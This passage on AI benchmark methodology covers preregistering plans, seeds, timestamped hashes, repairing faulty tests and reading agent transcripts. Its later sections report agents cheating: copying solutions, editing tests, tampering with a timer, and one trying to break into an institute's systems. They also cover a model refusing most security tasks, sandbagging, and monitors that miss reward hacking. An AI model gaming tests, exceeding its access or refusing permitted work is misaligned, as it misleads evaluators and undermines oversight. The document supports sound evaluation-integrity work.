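An evaluator who runs a model on their own machines can avoid much of this by controlling the hardware, software and batches, but then has to register those too. For a hosted model, the sampling seed is still worth recording with the saved outputs.

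A repeatable run with one sampling seed doesn't show how much the score varies between seeds. Suppose that five seeds give scores of 71%, 68%, 73%, 70% and 69% on the same chapters. The average is 70.2% and the standard deviation is 1.9 points, so readers can see that a two-point gap between systems might be chance. An evaluator who had fixed only the third seed would have reported 73% every time, with no sign that this score was high.

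More attempts at the same prompts are less informative than they seem, because they are not independent: a chapter that is hard for the system stays hard on every attempt. Let *n* be the number of chapters and *k* the number of attempts at each, and let *D* and *P* be the data variance and the prediction variance from the previous section. The standard deviation of the aggregate is then

√(*D*/*n* + *P*/(*n* × *k*))

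With a true rate of 70%, *D* and *P* add up to 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If each accounts for half, 200 chapters with three attempts each give a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Treating the 600 outputs as independent would give 1.9 points and overstate the score's precision. The 600 outputs hold as much information as 300 independent ones, and raising that number above 400 would require more chapters, however many attempts each chapter gets.

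The right standard deviation also depends on the registered claim. It is 1.3 points if the claim concerns only these 200 chapters, because their selection then adds no uncertainty, and 2.6 points if the claim concerns novels in general. Statisticians can estimate the separate parts of this uncertainty with mixed models, which treat differences between questions as a distinct source of variation. NIST's report AI 800-3 applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and concluded that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods do.

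### Seeds that nobody could have chosen

An evaluator who can choose the task seed freely can search for a favorable one without breaking any registered rule. Before registering, the evaluator runs the system once on all 5,000 chapters and calculates its score under each of 1,000 seeds, which requires no further runs. If the system's true rate is 70%, the best seed will show a score of about 80%. Some of that 10-point gain is luck that a new run wouldn't repeat, but if half the variance comes from the chapters, about half the gain remains because the seed selects chapters that suit the system. The evaluator can then register that seed, carry out the official run as planned, and expect a score of about 75%.

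An honestly chosen seed causes trouble too if the evaluator publishes it early. A developer who knows it can draw the same 200 chapters and adjust the system until it does well on them. The remedy is to keep everyone, including the evaluator, from knowing the seed until the system can no longer change:

1. The developer freezes the system and publishes a checksum of its files, or at least a dated version name.
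2. The evaluator registers the plan and names a public random value that doesn't exist yet, such as the numbers in a particular national lottery draw the following week.
3. The registration includes the exact rule for turning that value into seeds. One rule would be to join the lottery numbers to the words "task seed", put the result through a standard scrambling function, and read the first eight characters as a number. The words "sampling seed 1" would give a separate seed for the first attempt.
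4. Once the numbers are out, anyone can calculate the seeds, and the evaluator starts the run.

The rule must leave the evaluator no choices. It must specify a single lottery draw and a fallback in case that draw is cancelled, because an evaluator who could wait for another draw could pick a favorable one. The list of tasks also has to be long, or the program has to generate new tasks from the seed. If the public list had only 250 chapters, a developer could tune the system to all of them, and the draw would make no difference. Outsiders can't check that a company has frozen a hosted model, so they have to take the company's word for that first step.

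### What a timestamped hash proves

An evaluator can put any date on a plan kept in its own files. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, helps outsiders check that date. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the plan produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second plan with the same code. Before the run, the evaluator sends the code to an independent service, which signs it together with the date. After the run, the evaluator publishes the plan, and anyone can recalculate its code and compare it with the signed one.

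PRML, the tool in the Manifund appeal, stores nine fields in a file before the run, hashes the file with SHA-256 and obtains a timestamp from an outside authority. Users can also enter the hash in a public log. A program later checks the file and returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered". The developer claims only that this proves the pass mark was set before the run, not that the result is correct.

The evaluator can keep the plan secret until publishing it, which is useful when it contains test questions. But a hash hides only what others can't guess. If the only unknown in the file is the pass mark, a whole number from 0 to 100, a developer can hash all 101 versions and see which one matches the published hash. Adding a line of random characters to the file prevents this.

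Hofman and colleagues suggest the simpler method of saving the completed forms in the version-control system that already stores the project's code. This is convenient and keeps every later change visible. However, authors can set the dates themselves, so outsiders still need a date recorded by someone else.

A timestamp proves that the plan existed in its exact wording by a certain date, but not that the evaluator had yet to run the system. The evaluator could try configurations until one passes, then timestamp a plan that uses it. They could also timestamp four plans, with pass marks of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and publish only the most convenient one. Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted let authors keep a registration private until they are ready, so outsiders may never learn of the other three. To rule this out, the evaluator can leave the plan with the client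 or an auditor beforehand, or use a registry that lists every entry under the evaluator's name.

Because researchers may explore before they register a plan, Vaccaro would require them to include a history of their pilot work. They would state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the plan, and confirm that they have not begun collecting the study's data. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier, especially when others can inspect the outputs and the code. Trying fifteen prompts is not wrong, but readers need to know the number to judge how surprising the result is.

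*PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, relies more on outside feedback. If a reviewer requires even a small change to the plan, a run that the evaluator has secretly completed no longer matches it. The evaluator can easily run a language model again under the revised plan, but that is a real run of the registered plan. The evaluator still has a good idea from the secret run of how the system will score, so outside feedback works best when combined with tasks that nobody could have drawn earlier.

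Readers also need evidence from the run itself to check that the plan came before the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, states that its plan was timestamped before the manuscript appeared as a preprint, and it lists its deviations from the plan. The timestamp lets readers compare the plan with the paper. But the plan could have been written after the data were collected and before the preprint appeared, so this order alone doesn't show that the plan came before the results.

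The public random value from the previous section can close this gap. The hash shows that the plan existed by a certain day. If a program generates new tasks from a lottery draw held after that day, nobody can have produced outputs for those tasks before the draw, so the plan must predate the run. This doesn't work for a fixed public test set, because an evaluator could have run the system on it and saved the outputs before registering the plan. PRML has a related gap, which its developer names as the tool's main technical weakness. It doesn't yet have a standard way to connect a registered plan to evidence from the run that followed.

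Not everyone needs this much proof. An assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. That may well be enough for the firm and its client, who both have the plan. But a member of the public who reads only the final certificate does not have it, nor does a competitor or a regulator who was not party to the agreement.

### Which proposal to use

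Several proposals describe how to register an evaluation, but they have different purposes.

Registered Reports, a publishing format that began in the experimental sciences, go further than a timestamp. Researchers submit their question and methods to reviewers, and run the experiment only after the reviewers judge the proposal worthwhile. The format also helps with unpublished failures, because the reviewers decide before anyone knows the result. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried it in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues consider it harder to carry out than ordinary registration, because it depends on finding qualified reviewers, while a timestamp needs only a willing third party.

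The first three phases of PREP-Eval set the goals, design and project plan, and end with a public or private registration. The evaluator then collects and analyzes the data, draws conclusions, and files a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues don't recommend PREP-Eval for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work, or routine tests whose methods and criteria are already standard. That last exception needs care, because the settings around a standard benchmark are often still undecided. Carro and colleagues answer the complaint about extra work by noting that registration mostly moves the work earlier, when mistakes do less harm. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute uses registration to speed up its evaluations.

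NIST's draft, AI 800-2, is broader still, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse the results. Its practices are voluntary and are meant for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to document what they want to measure and how they will use the result, to treat internet access as an especially important choice, and to report uncertainty with every score. The Manifund appeal adds that the draft compares documenting criteria in advance with scientific preregistration.

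The Network's guidance builds on this draft and calls preregistration best practice. It uses the term in an unusual sense to mean that evaluators write, review and approve both the planned experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model. Writing the report with blanks for the numbers is a good test of the plan, because a missing rule for refusals or a vague metric leaves a sentence that nobody can finish. However, the definition doesn't include a public timestamp, so it mainly protects an organisation from its own later choices.

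| Proposal | Designed for | Before the run | Main limit for a generation benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | Models that predict outcomes from data | Part A before training, part B before testing | No fields for prompts, judges or a pass mark |
| Registered Reports | Scientific studies | Reviewers assess the question and the methods | Needs qualified reviewers and time |
| PREP-Eval | AI evaluations of most kinds | Goals, design and plan, then registration | Heavy for small or urgent tests |
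| Vaccaro's template | Behavioural experiments with AI agents | Model, prompts, settings, pilot history and analysis | Relies on an honest account of the pilots |
| NIST's draft | Automated benchmarks | Documented objectives and procedures | Voluntary, and broader than registration |
| The Network's guidance | Outside evaluators | Approved experiments and draft reports | No public timestamp in its definition |

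Vaccaro's template comes closest to what a generation benchmark needs, because it covers prompts, retries, refusals and the judge's version. It was written for testing hypotheses about behaviour, so the evaluator has to use the template's space for decision rules to state the pass mark and the combining rule. Adding PREP-Eval's final report and an outside timestamp would complete the template.

The evidence that registration improves results comes from other fields. Vaccaro cites research in which registered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects than unregistered ones, and more often report no effect. This is expected if registration limits flexible analysis. But Hofman and colleagues warn that careful researchers may be more likely to register, in which case part of the difference would have existed without registration.

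AI benchmarks offer few examples of preregistration to study. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations in a standard form, includes a field for preregistration. According to the Manifund appeal, a check of 635 benchmarks found that field filled in for 0.0% of them.

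## What may be changed once results are in?

Even a detailed registration can't cover every problem. While grading the book summaries, the evaluator may find a damaged chapter file, notice that the judge misreads a common format, or decide that the pass mark was badly chosen. The strict rule in all these cases is to judge the run by its registered pass mark and apply any new pass mark only to a new run. A system that scores 68% against a registered 70% has failed, even if the evaluator comes to believe that 65% would have been enough. The evaluator may register 65% for a later run on new chapters, but this can't change the present verdict, because meeting a pass mark chosen with the score in view is not evidence about the system.

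### When the test itself is wrong

The rule is hard to defend when the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs hidden tests on an agent's repairs to real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. An evaluator who counted such failures because the plan said so would report an inaccurate result. Registration shows only that the evaluator made the choices in advance, and those choices may still be poor.

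If a test rejects good work, failing it means little, but that doesn't show the system would have passed a sound test. If the test is proven faulty, the evaluator may therefore withdraw the verdict, leaving the run with neither a pass nor a fail. The evaluator needs a new run to announce a pass, unless the fault is confined to the grader. In that case, the evaluator can regrade all the stored outputs against the original pass mark and publish the result as an amendment.

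An evaluator can use withdrawn verdicts to choose results. If they look for faults only after a failure, and find one every time, they can void runs until one passes. How easily this can happen depends largely on what counts as a fault, which several organisations had to decide in 2026.

### Faulty questions

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws. Most of the flawed problems had tests that required one particular implementation or checked for behaviour missing from the description. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including OpenAI, could reproduce details of problems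 or solutions from their training data. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and did not publish corrected scores.

Using this audit to correct the scores would have been a mistake. It covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Deleting the 82 flawed problems could have raised it to as much as 97% with no change in the system, while any undeserved passes on the 362 problems outside the audit would still have counted.

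OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a broader audit, which also looked for tests that an incomplete repair could pass. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). Models had reached 80.3%, higher than the share of sound tasks by either count, so they must have passed some broken tasks. OpenAI again published no corrected scores.

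OpenAI competed on both benchmarks, so it had an interest in finding fault with them. But abandoning a benchmark discards everyone's scores without turning any failing result into a pass.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead repaired its benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores after a human review. A month later, the changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) recorded that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of models stayed similar. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2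 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch began by rescoring a selection of notable models.

Repairing a benchmark's questions can make a pass mark easier or harder to reach, even if the number stays the same. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from 50 problems to 43. A system that had solved 20 of the 50, none of them among the seven removed, would rise from 40% to 46.5% without solving anything new. An evaluator who had registered a pass mark of 45% on the old set therefore can't reuse it, and has to register one for the new set and run the system again.

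### Faulty scoring

METR's correction in March 2026 left the tasks alone. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve for the probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's program was supposed to find the values that best fit the results, but it also penalised large values of β, which made every curve too flat.

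For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer horizon. If a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, solving the formula for *h* gives 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours if β is 1 and 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The post does not identify who found the mistake, but it charts the old and new values for every model.

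In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3. The old rule had worked as written, but ARC Prize concluded that it measured the wrong thing. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with a human baseline, which was originally the second-best human on that level, and a level could earn at most 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck affected this baseline in tests with people, and that players who beat it easily on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records the new rule, which uses the median human as the baseline and lets a level earn up to 115%. The formula is the same for every system and needs only action counts, so ARC Prize could apply it to old runs without repeating them.

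The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the benchmark's contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", because its designers chose a scale that guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. The criticism of the scale is fair, since a baseline taken from successful human players is bound to suit people. But the April change made high scores easier for machines too, which suggests that the designers were not trying to exaggerate the gap.

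### Telling a repair from tuning

Repairing a test means correcting an error in it, while tuning means searching for a version that gives a preferred result. Both can raise the same score by the same amount, so the size of the increase doesn't show which one took place.

The evaluator should be able to state the fault without mentioning who gains from fixing it. "The tests require a name that the description doesn't give" and "the program makes every curve too flat" both meet this condition. METR's post also examines alternatives that correct no error. Leaving out tasks whose text is public would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would turn a pass into a fail if the bar were ten hours. METR considered this a reasonable way to calculate the horizon, but no more correct than its own, so it published the lower figure without replacing the main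 one. ARC Prize's change was part repair and part redesign. A baseline that depends on one lucky player is plainly faulty, but choosing a limit of 115% rather than 110% corrects no fault. Scores under the new formula shouldn't be judged against a bar registered under the old one.

Where possible, people should decide on a change without knowing its effect. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, but they knew that every task they were reviewing was under suspicion. A better method is to mix suspect items with ordinary ones. In the earlier example of a system with 140 successes on 200 items, dropping 14 flawed items from the 60 failures raised the score from 70% to 75.3%, just over the pass mark. Suppose reviewers instead judge all 200 items by the same standard without seeing the outcomes,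 and also reject 28 of the successes. The score is then 112/158, or 70.9%, and the system still fails.

Blinding is harder when the fault is in the scoring code, because anyone who changes the code can see the new scores within minutes. The evaluator can at least publicly commit to the change before publishing its effect, as Epoch did in May.

A repair also has to apply to every system. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness only after GPT-5.6 Sol scored low, but the deletion of the model's reasoning was a real fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's François Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings because they were not developed for the benchmark and any user of the company's interface can turn them on. He conceded "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and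 the cost. OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is harder to accept, because it set Sol's new score of 38.3% against the 30.2% that Opus 5 had earned without any equivalent change.

Readers need both the old and the new results, because otherwise they can't tell whether a pass depends on the correction. METR's chart shows both, and Epoch kept the first version of FrontierMath available.

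Finally, the version number should change, so that nobody mistakenly compares scores from two different tests. Epoch called its corrected set v2. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new number when the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, but METR kept that number after the March correction. Two horizons labelled 1.1, one from February and one from April, can come from different calculations, and readers learn this only from the dated log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* likewise keeps the benchmark's name and adds a note that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. A separate name is clearer, as when ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code during the games and reported this as a test in the "PRO-LONG harness".

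An amendment that meets these conditions should state its date, the reason for it, who made the decision and which results they had already seen. The last item matters most to a sceptical reader, because a change hardly needs defending if the person who made it had not yet seen any results.

### Trouble that an evaluator can foresee

Many faults are predictable in kind, and the registration can say what will happen if they occur. The evaluator then follows the plan instead of amending it. For the chapter benchmark, the rules might be:

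| Trouble | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling effect | Two or more systems score above 95% | Report passes but no ranking, and use harder chapters in the next run |
| Unreliable judge | The judge agrees with people on fewer than 90 of 100 control summaries | Discard all its grades and use the registered backup judge |
| Faulty chapters | Two of three blind reviewers reject a chapter | Remove it for every system, then check whether the verdict depends on it |
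| Memorised material | A system can recite a published summary of the chapter | Treat the chapter as faulty |

The control summaries used to check the judge have to come from outside the systems under test. The evaluator can then check the judge before grading begins and decide whether to keep it without knowing any system's score.

To check whether a verdict depends on the removed chapters, the evaluator counts them all as successes, then all as failures, and keeps the verdict only if it is the same both ways. Suppose a system succeeds on 136 of 200 chapters, and the reviewers remove six of the chapters it failed. Its score on the rest is 136/194, or 70.1%, just above a pass mark of 70%. With the six counted as failures it scores 68%, and with the six counted as successes it scores 71%. The evaluator therefore can't give a verdict from this run, and needs six replacement chapters or a new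 run.

METR's tracker illustrates the risk of having no rule for the ceiling. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, along with a notice that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The warning is sound, since the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The timing mattered little because METR was publishing an estimate rather than a verdict. But an evaluator with a pass mark of 20 hours could write such a notice after seeing the result and use it to dismiss an unwelcome pass or fail.

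### Near misses

Passing a system that scores 68% against a bar of 70%, because the difference is within the margin of error, amounts to lowering the bar. The margin extends in both directions, so the system's true rate could as easily be 66% as 70%, and evaluators rarely use the same argument to fail a system that scores 71%. In the example with 200 items and a bar of 75%, accepting scores of 73% or higher would raise the weaker system's chance of passing from 7% to about 20%.

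An evaluator can guard against bad luck by registering, before the first run, more chapters or a rule for a second run. If a near miss leads to an unplanned second run, the report has to include both runs, because two independent tries nearly double the weaker system's chance of passing, to about 13%.

A report of a near miss should begin with the registered result: "The system scored 68% and did not reach the pass mark of 70%." Any other analysis belongs under a separate heading, labelled exploratory, meaning that the evaluator chose it after seeing the data. The evaluator might report there that the system scored 74% on chapters under 5,000 words, one of nine subgroups examined. Such a finding can suggest a claim about short chapters for the next registration, but it can't support a pass in this one.

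### Why somebody has to compare the report with the plan

Registration achieves little if nobody enforces it, as clinical trials show. Before a trial begins, medical researchers register the outcomes they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Reporting different outcomes without saying so is called outcome switching, and it is equivalent to changing a benchmark's metric after the run.

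In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial, and wrote to the journal about the 58 trials with unexplained differences. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and added more than five undeclared new outcomes per trial. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, typically after about three months. All five had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to explain such changes.

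Not every difference shows that someone was searching for a better result, and six weeks in five journals is a small sample. But the journals' editors and reviewers could have looked up the registrations, and outcomes still changed without explanation in most of the papers. An AI evaluation often has no editor. The report should therefore print each registered entry beside what the evaluator did, and someone with no stake in the result should compare the two before anyone announces a pass. Much of this checking is easier than in medicine, because a program can compare model versions, seeds, prompts and pass marks.

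## What do transcripts show that scores hide?

A report can match its registered plan in every entry and still give a false verdict, because checking the report against the plan doesn't show what the system did on each task. Suppose a system passes 150 of 200 tasks, for a score of 75%. It may have done all 150 properly, or done 120 properly and found the answers to the other 30 online, or done 170 properly and had the grader wrongly reject 20. Somebody has to read the transcripts to tell these cases apart. Several groups have examined large numbers of ag
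transcripts and found errors in both directions.

### Passes that came from a shortcut

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its old evaluation records for passes that agents had not earned. In their December 2025 write-up, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it, which makes the measurement invalid. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. It covers two kinds of cheating: solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

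CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had three language models review each one (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each model received a list of known shortcuts for the benchmark, the official score and information about the intended solution. The models rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful shortcut before CAISI reported it. They could not check every transcript that the models had cleared, so the resulting shares are lower bounds.

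| Benchmark | What agents did | Kind | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the software that already contained the repair | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks, or wrote code that suited only the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed the server by a generic method instead of using the security hole | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

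These shares combine all the models, but the cases were spread unevenly among them. On SWE-bench Verified, each model attempted 498 tasks once. CAISI found five cases of grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, and two of solution contamination, both by o3. o4-mini's share is therefore 5/498, and removing the void passes would lower its score by one percentage point. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three cases and o3 for one. The higher rate on CVE-Bench came from a set of only 15 tasks, a few of which had loopholes that several models found independently. When different models pass a task in the same odd way, the task is probably flawed.

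Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI examined for this tried to guess the hidden answer on at least one Cybench task, and every guess was wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files in eight cases, but this had no effect because the grader restores those files before scoring. A pass rate does not show these attempts, although the same edits might have earned passes from a grader that did not restore the files.

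Some of these agents had not broken any stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench prompts did not forbid searching for answers online, and that its CVE-Bench prompts did not require agents to use the security hole being tested. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that its SWE-bench Verified setup differed from theirs, because it allowed internet access and they did not.

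The low rates in CAISI's records are no guide to newer models or other benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 amount to almost 16 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks, although the model might have lost a few of them by chance in any rerun. A model that copies an answer might still have been able to work it out, as the 237 suggest, but the original run provides no evidence either way.

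### Failures that were not real attempts

In a 2025 case study, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts to find out whether its pass rates reflected what the models could do. Nine models had each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles where the agent has to find a hidden string. The newest models had solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

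People first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, looking for bugs and signs that the setup was limiting a model. The researchers then counted messages, message types and tool calls across the whole set. They also searched for particular phrases and had another language model check messages from a subset of the transcripts for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided".

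The manual reading showed that one model, which the study calls B4, often refused to do the tasks. The pass rate did not distinguish these refusals from other failures. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

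UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted. How much the refusals lowered the score depends on how they were spread across tasks, because the institute counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 20% chance of success on each real attempt would solve a task 89% of the time with ten real attempts, and 79% of the time with seven real attempts and three refusals. If it refused all ten times, it would never solve the task. Some of B4's refusals do seem to have been concentrated on particular tasks, since it hardly used its programming tools on seven of ten tasks that no model solved.

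Three other models stopped working on some tasks after a first attempt and declared the task impossible, summarised their progress or asked the user for help. Three models also called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although they were supposed to call one in every message. UK AISI thought that better prompts might raise these rates, so some of the failures may have been due more to the software around the model than to its skill at security.

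UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter official summary, mentions a model that refused in 10% of its attempts but leaves out B4's 30%. Anyone who read only the summary would underestimate the problem.

The study had no fixed protocol for the manual reading and didn't test whether the models would have solved more tasks under different prompts. The manual sample included only failures, so it provides little evidence about void passes. The message counts do rule out one kind, a pass in a single message, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader.

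### What an automated reader misses

An evaluator who uses language models to read transcripts needs to know how often the models miss something. Partly to measure this, METR released MALT in October 2025. It contains 10,919 labelled transcripts, some with more than one label, from 21 models on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research.

| Label | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Bypassed or ignored the task's constraints, without prompting | 103 |
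| Gave up with ample resources left, without prompting | 32 |
| Reasoned about features of the task, without prompting | 15 |
| Other behaviour, such as hard-coded answers, without prompting | 34 |
| Refused, underperformed or sabotaged the task on instruction | 1,505 |
| Harmless, confirmed by people | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, not checked by people | 8,229 |

METR found the unprompted shortcuts by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using automated classifiers. People reviewed each one before METR included it. METR warns that the label counts don't show how common the behaviours are, because it looked hardest where it expected to find them. It also estimates that 6% of the unchecked transcripts have the wrong label. That would be about 490 transcripts, more than twice the number of confirmed unprompted cases.

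METR then asked various language models to rate the reviewed transcripts for suspicious behaviour from 0 to 10. The best monitor ranked a random example of reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way) above a random harmless run 96% of the time, and the figure for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) was 91%. An evaluator using such a monitor has to choose a threshold rating above which people will read the transcript. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless runs, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

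The effect of these rates depends on how rare the shortcuts are. Suppose a system has 1,000 passes, of which 20 are void. A monitor with METR's rates for reward hacking would flag about 17 of the void passes and 49 of the 980 honest ones. People would have to read 66 transcripts, and the monitor would miss three void passes. If only three passes in 1,000 were void, there would be about 50 false alarms for two or three real cases. An evaluator who voided every flagged pass without reading it would discard far more honest passes than void ones.

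Some of the monitors' mistakes were obvious. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not interfered with the timing. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found obvious cases that its monitors had missed.

Monitors may do worse in practice than on MALT. Nearly all the sandbagging examples come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was told to underperform, and METR had another model edit those instructions out of Claude's stated reasoning. A model that underperformed without being told to might be subtler. The reward hacking in the set is genuine, but there are only 103 cases, which limits how precisely they can measure a monitor's performance.

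Newer models still tried to take shortcuts. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it monitored on its cyber tasks in 2026 tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert.

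These are rates of attempts, so they don't mean that 14.1% of GPT-5.4's passes were void. The institute's staff read transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published result. Removing shortcuts can be much harder when many succeed, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who took the shortcut?

A 2026 audit of agent leaderboards found at least 28 submissions with cheating across nine benchmarks, including the top three on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Such a total can include cheating by both models and people, because a submission combines a model with a scaffold, the software that a builder puts around the model to give it tools and instructions, and the answers can come from either.

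Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* distinguishes cheating from reward hacking. Cheating is when a builder alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, and it leads to removal of the whole submission. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole, and it reduces the affected trial's score to zero.

| Submission | What happened | Who did it | Consequence |
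|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, on Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Changed the time limits | The builder, who claimed not to know that this was cheating | The builder resubmitted |
| OB-1, later | Stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program | The builder | Removal, followed by a public apology |
| Pilot | Uploaded each task's tests along with the agent | The builder, who called it an accident | Removal, with an invitation to resubmit |
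| ForgeCode | Fetched solutions from the internet and put them in its own instruction file | The agent, by Terminal-Bench's account | A score of zero for those trials |

Responsibility is hardest to assign in the ForgeCode case. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several trials it filled the file with a solution it had downloaded. Anyone who saw only the finished file could easily conclude that the builder had put the answer there. A reader needs a transcript that starts before the file exists to tell who did it. Even a complete transcript wouldn't settle Pilot's case, because it could show that the tests were available to the agent but not whether the builder had meant to include them.

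Sometimes a benchmark's official code leaks answers to the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used automated log analysis to examine a scaffold from τ-bench's official code and found real benchmark tasks among the worked examples it shows the model. Evaluators who used this scaffold as supplied therefore leaked part of the test.

A pass is void no matter who supplied the answer, but who supplied it matters a great deal for conclusions about the model. Pilot's builder could have uploaded the tests with any model, whereas an agent that looks up solutions by itself may also do so in a different scaffold.

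### Good work scored as failure

An evaluator who reads only the transcripts of passing runs can lower a score but will miss any successes that were marked as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such successes in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents operate websites and desktop software by clicking and typing, much as a person would.

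| Benchmark | Failures examined | Good work rejected by the grader | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
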